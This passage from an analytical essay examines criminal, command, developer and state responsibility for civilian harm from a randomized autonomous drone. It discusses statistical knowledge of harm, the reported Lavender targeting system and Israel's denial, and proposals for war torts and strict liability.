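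*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) describes three gaps, one of which is the treatment of risk-taking. Another concerns people who fail to act, such as an operator who sees that the drone has drawn route C over a crowd and doesn't cancel the flight. Failing to take the precautions in Article 57 is not a war crime in itself. Most national legal systems can punish a person who had a duty to prevent harm and did nothing, and Additional Protocol I requires states to suppress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute has no general rule of this kind, and scholars disagree about whether it covers omissions. Most systems also require that the person was able to act, so an operator can't be guilty of failing to stop a drone that draws its route after losing radio contact.

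Neither treaty defines a separate crime for every kind of indiscriminate attack. International judges have partly filled this gap by treating such attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo points out that this is awkward because a person who fires without a proper target usually has a different state of mind from one who aims at civilians.

### Whether the approver knows that someone will be hurt

At 0.0001 per mission, the chance that a single mission harms a civilian is tiny. Over 50,000 independent missions, the chance of at least one harmful mission is

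1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

The expected number is five. An official who approves the whole program can be virtually certain that it will hurt somebody, although no single mission is likely to.

A company that builds many skyscrapers can be almost sure that some workers will die, but the law doesn't treat its directors like people who know that a particular act will kill a particular person. Kenneth Simons, a law professor, defends a distinction of this kind in "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012). The American Law Institute draws a similar line in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law. It advises courts to count near certainty of harm as intent only if the defendant knew that the victim would be a particular person or a member of a small group in a limited area.

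One reason for the distinction is that certainty depends on how the decisions are divided. If one official approves all 50,000 missions, harm is 99.3% likely. If ten officials approve 5,000 each, the victims are the same, but each official faces only a 39% chance of harm, so none is virtually certain of it. A test based only on the total chance of harm would encourage governments to split approvals into small batches, and would make a very safe program look criminal once it had run for long enough.

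The military benefits also add up. If one mission is worth a 0.0001 risk, 50,000 similar missions are normally worth 50,000 such risks. The official who signs for the whole program should still have to write down that they expect about five harmful missions and explain why the program is worth it.

The case for treating the official's knowledge as ordinary knowledge is stronger if the risk falls on a small group. Suppose route C always passes over the same village of 300 people, and the official expects five harmful missions there. The official could warn or visit the villagers, or move the route, and can't claim that the victims were only statistical. Even then, a war crime would require an unlawful attack as well as knowledge.

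### Why command responsibility fits badly

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for some crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The crime must have resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The commander is responsible only if they knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, suppress it or report it for investigation.

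Article 28 may not close the gap, even though "should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty, because it requires a crime by someone else. Rethinking SLIC points out that a robot has no guilty mind, so it may be unable to commit that crime. A commander who ignores signs that a soldier is about to kill civilians can be guilty under Article 28, but the article doesn't cover a commander who ignores the same signs about a drone.

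Command responsibility applies if a human subordinate uses the drone criminally. For example, a lieutenant who wants to kill civilians might keep canceling missions and trying new random seeds until the drone selects the target beside their homes. A commander who should have noticed the canceled missions, and did nothing, could be liable for the lieutenant's crime.

The first incident changes what a commander has to do, even if no subordinate committed a crime. The commander should preserve the log, report the injury, ground similar flights until someone has replayed the decision, and compare the fleet's record with the certificate. Additional Protocol I also requires commanders to prevent and report breaches by people under their control. Approving the same mixture the next day is a new decision, because the commander now has new evidence. Avoiding the incident report does not reduce the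 commander's responsibility.

### Four officers

| Officer | Decision | Result | Moral blame | Crime under the ICC's strict standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves the certified mixture over a crowd | One person injured | None, if the risk was justified | No |
| 2 | Makes the same decision | No harm | The same as officer 1 | No |
| 3 | Adds an untested route without approval | No harm | Serious | Probably not |
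| 4 | Continues unchanged after two incidents | More harm likely | Usually the most serious | Probably not |

Officers 1 and 2 deserve the same judgment because the random number was the only difference between them. Officer 1 has more to do afterward, including taking part in an inquiry and helping to ensure that the victim gets compensation.

Officer 3 is more blameworthy than officer 1, although nobody was hurt, because officer 3 exposed people to an unmeasured risk and bypassed the officials who could have refused it. A military court could punish officer 3 for disobeying orders or neglecting a duty, even without an injury. But the conduct would not be a grave breach under the provisions on attacks, which require death or serious injury.

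Officer 4's position depends on the pattern of incidents. If one incident occurred in each of two successive sets of 100 missions, as in the earlier example, a defect that raises the harm rate to 0.01 is about 99% likely, and the chance of at least one more harmful mission in the next 100 is about 63%. Continuing without an investigation would be reckless unless there was some exceptional military need, but a 63% chance falls short of virtual certainty. Over the next 500 missions the chance would be about 98%, but relying on that figure raises the problem of statistical knowledge again.

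The Rome Statute therefore distinguishes poorly between these officers. Its strict standard is reasonable for a court that handles the gravest crimes, but it leaves armed forces to deal with officers 3 and 4 through their own discipline and national criminal law.

### The reported error rate of Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had knowingly accepted a high rate of error from an AI system called Lavender. According to the six Israeli intelligence officers it cited, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000. The officers said the army approved wide use of the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found it about 90% accurate. In a passage that Bo quotes, one officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing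 a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

If the report is right, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 of 37,000 people, or 10%, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Lavender did not choose at random, but approving it with a known error rate resembles approving a distribution. Its risk is much larger than the drone's. At a 10% error rate, attacking 44 independently chosen people carries a 99% chance of attacking at least one by mistake, while the drone, at its average rate, would have to fly about 46,000 missions to reach a 99% chance of harm.

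A wrongly marked person also differs from a bystander near a depot because that person is the target of the attack. The law permits incidental harm to bystanders within limits, but proportionality can't justify deliberately attacking a civilian, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Under the ICC's strict standard, a prosecutor might still struggle to convict an officer who believed each target was 90% likely to be a militant. Recklessness would be easier to prove, especially if the officer had only 20 seconds to check.

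Bo observes that states have not agreed on how much error to tolerate, or on what error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate. Comparing machines with soldiers doesn't resolve this, because there are few statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets.

### Certifiers and developers

The people who design and approve the distribution may have more influence over the harm than the officer who launches the drone, but they are harder to prosecute. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that an attack with an intelligent weapon is always the act of its user, even if the weapon hits something the user didn't intend. A war crime also needs a link to an armed conflict, and programmers usually work in peacetime and not for a particular war. Bo thinks programmers can be held responsible if they could foresee the crime, because their choices continue to control the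 weapon after delivery.

Gaeta also raises the possibility of prosecuting weapons reviewers. If the duty in Article 36 applied to individuals as well as states, a reviewer who seriously violated it might be criminally liable. Gaeta says this idea still needs study. Under such a rule, a reviewer who approved the drone without asking for the route probabilities might face prosecution, but one who had read all the evidence would be at little risk.

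Moral responsibility is easier to assign. Davidovic and Regan argue in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that a state must test AI weapons rigorously before fielding them, keep testing them afterward, and introduce them gradually in clearly defined conditions. A certifier who approves the drone for untested conditions has failed in that duty, whether or not anyone is hurt.

A developer's responsibility depends largely on whether it reported the risks honestly. If the contractor measured a 0.03 risk on route C and reported 0.01, officials never accepted the real distribution, and most of the blame belongs to the contractor. If the contractor clearly reported 0.03, the blame shifts to the officials who approved it.

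American civil law similarly protects military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). To qualify, the contractor must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the contractor warned the government about any dangers it knew of but the government didn't. A detailed certificate for the drone could therefore protect its manufacturer. A victim might be unable to sue the government instead, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in a foreign country.

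### State responsibility and war torts

A state acts through its armed forces, so it can be responsible even if no individual committed a crime. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands. Gaeta argues that this responsibility includes what intelligent weapons do when a state's forces use them, even if nobody intended the result, because otherwise it would be nearly impossible to establish that a state had broken the law in combat. The drone is an easier case because the state itself approved the probabilities.

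But a state is responsible only if it has broken a rule. If the flight was lawful and the risk was justified, the person injured in the market has no general right to compensation under international law, though states sometimes pay voluntarily.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, has proposed "war torts" for cases in which no individual is guilty. A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim compensation. *War Torts*, the original 2016 proposal, argues that autonomous weapons can't commit war crimes if such crimes require willful action, and that punishing a machine would serve little purpose. States would instead be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons. In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful acts that harm civilians, and only this wider version would clearly cover mission 212.

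Strict liability would suit randomized weapons well because their owners have already estimated how often they will cause harm. If the probability of harm were 0.0001 per mission and each harmful mission led to $1 million in compensation, the state should set aside $100 for every flight. Raising the probability of route C from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase this to $150, so commanders who benefit from the unpredictability would also have to pay for the extra risk. Victims would have to prove only that the drone had injured them, not that the draw was rigged or the design defective.

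A state could owe compensation in addition to obeying the legal limits on attacks. If compensation replaced those limits, a rich state might treat the payments as the price of permission to harm civilians, which would be a serious problem. States may also refuse to join such a system, and victims in a war zone may be unable to show which side injured them. Without needing a treaty, a state that wants to use randomized weapons could promise compensation in its own law before the first flight and give victims access to enough of the log to prove their claims.
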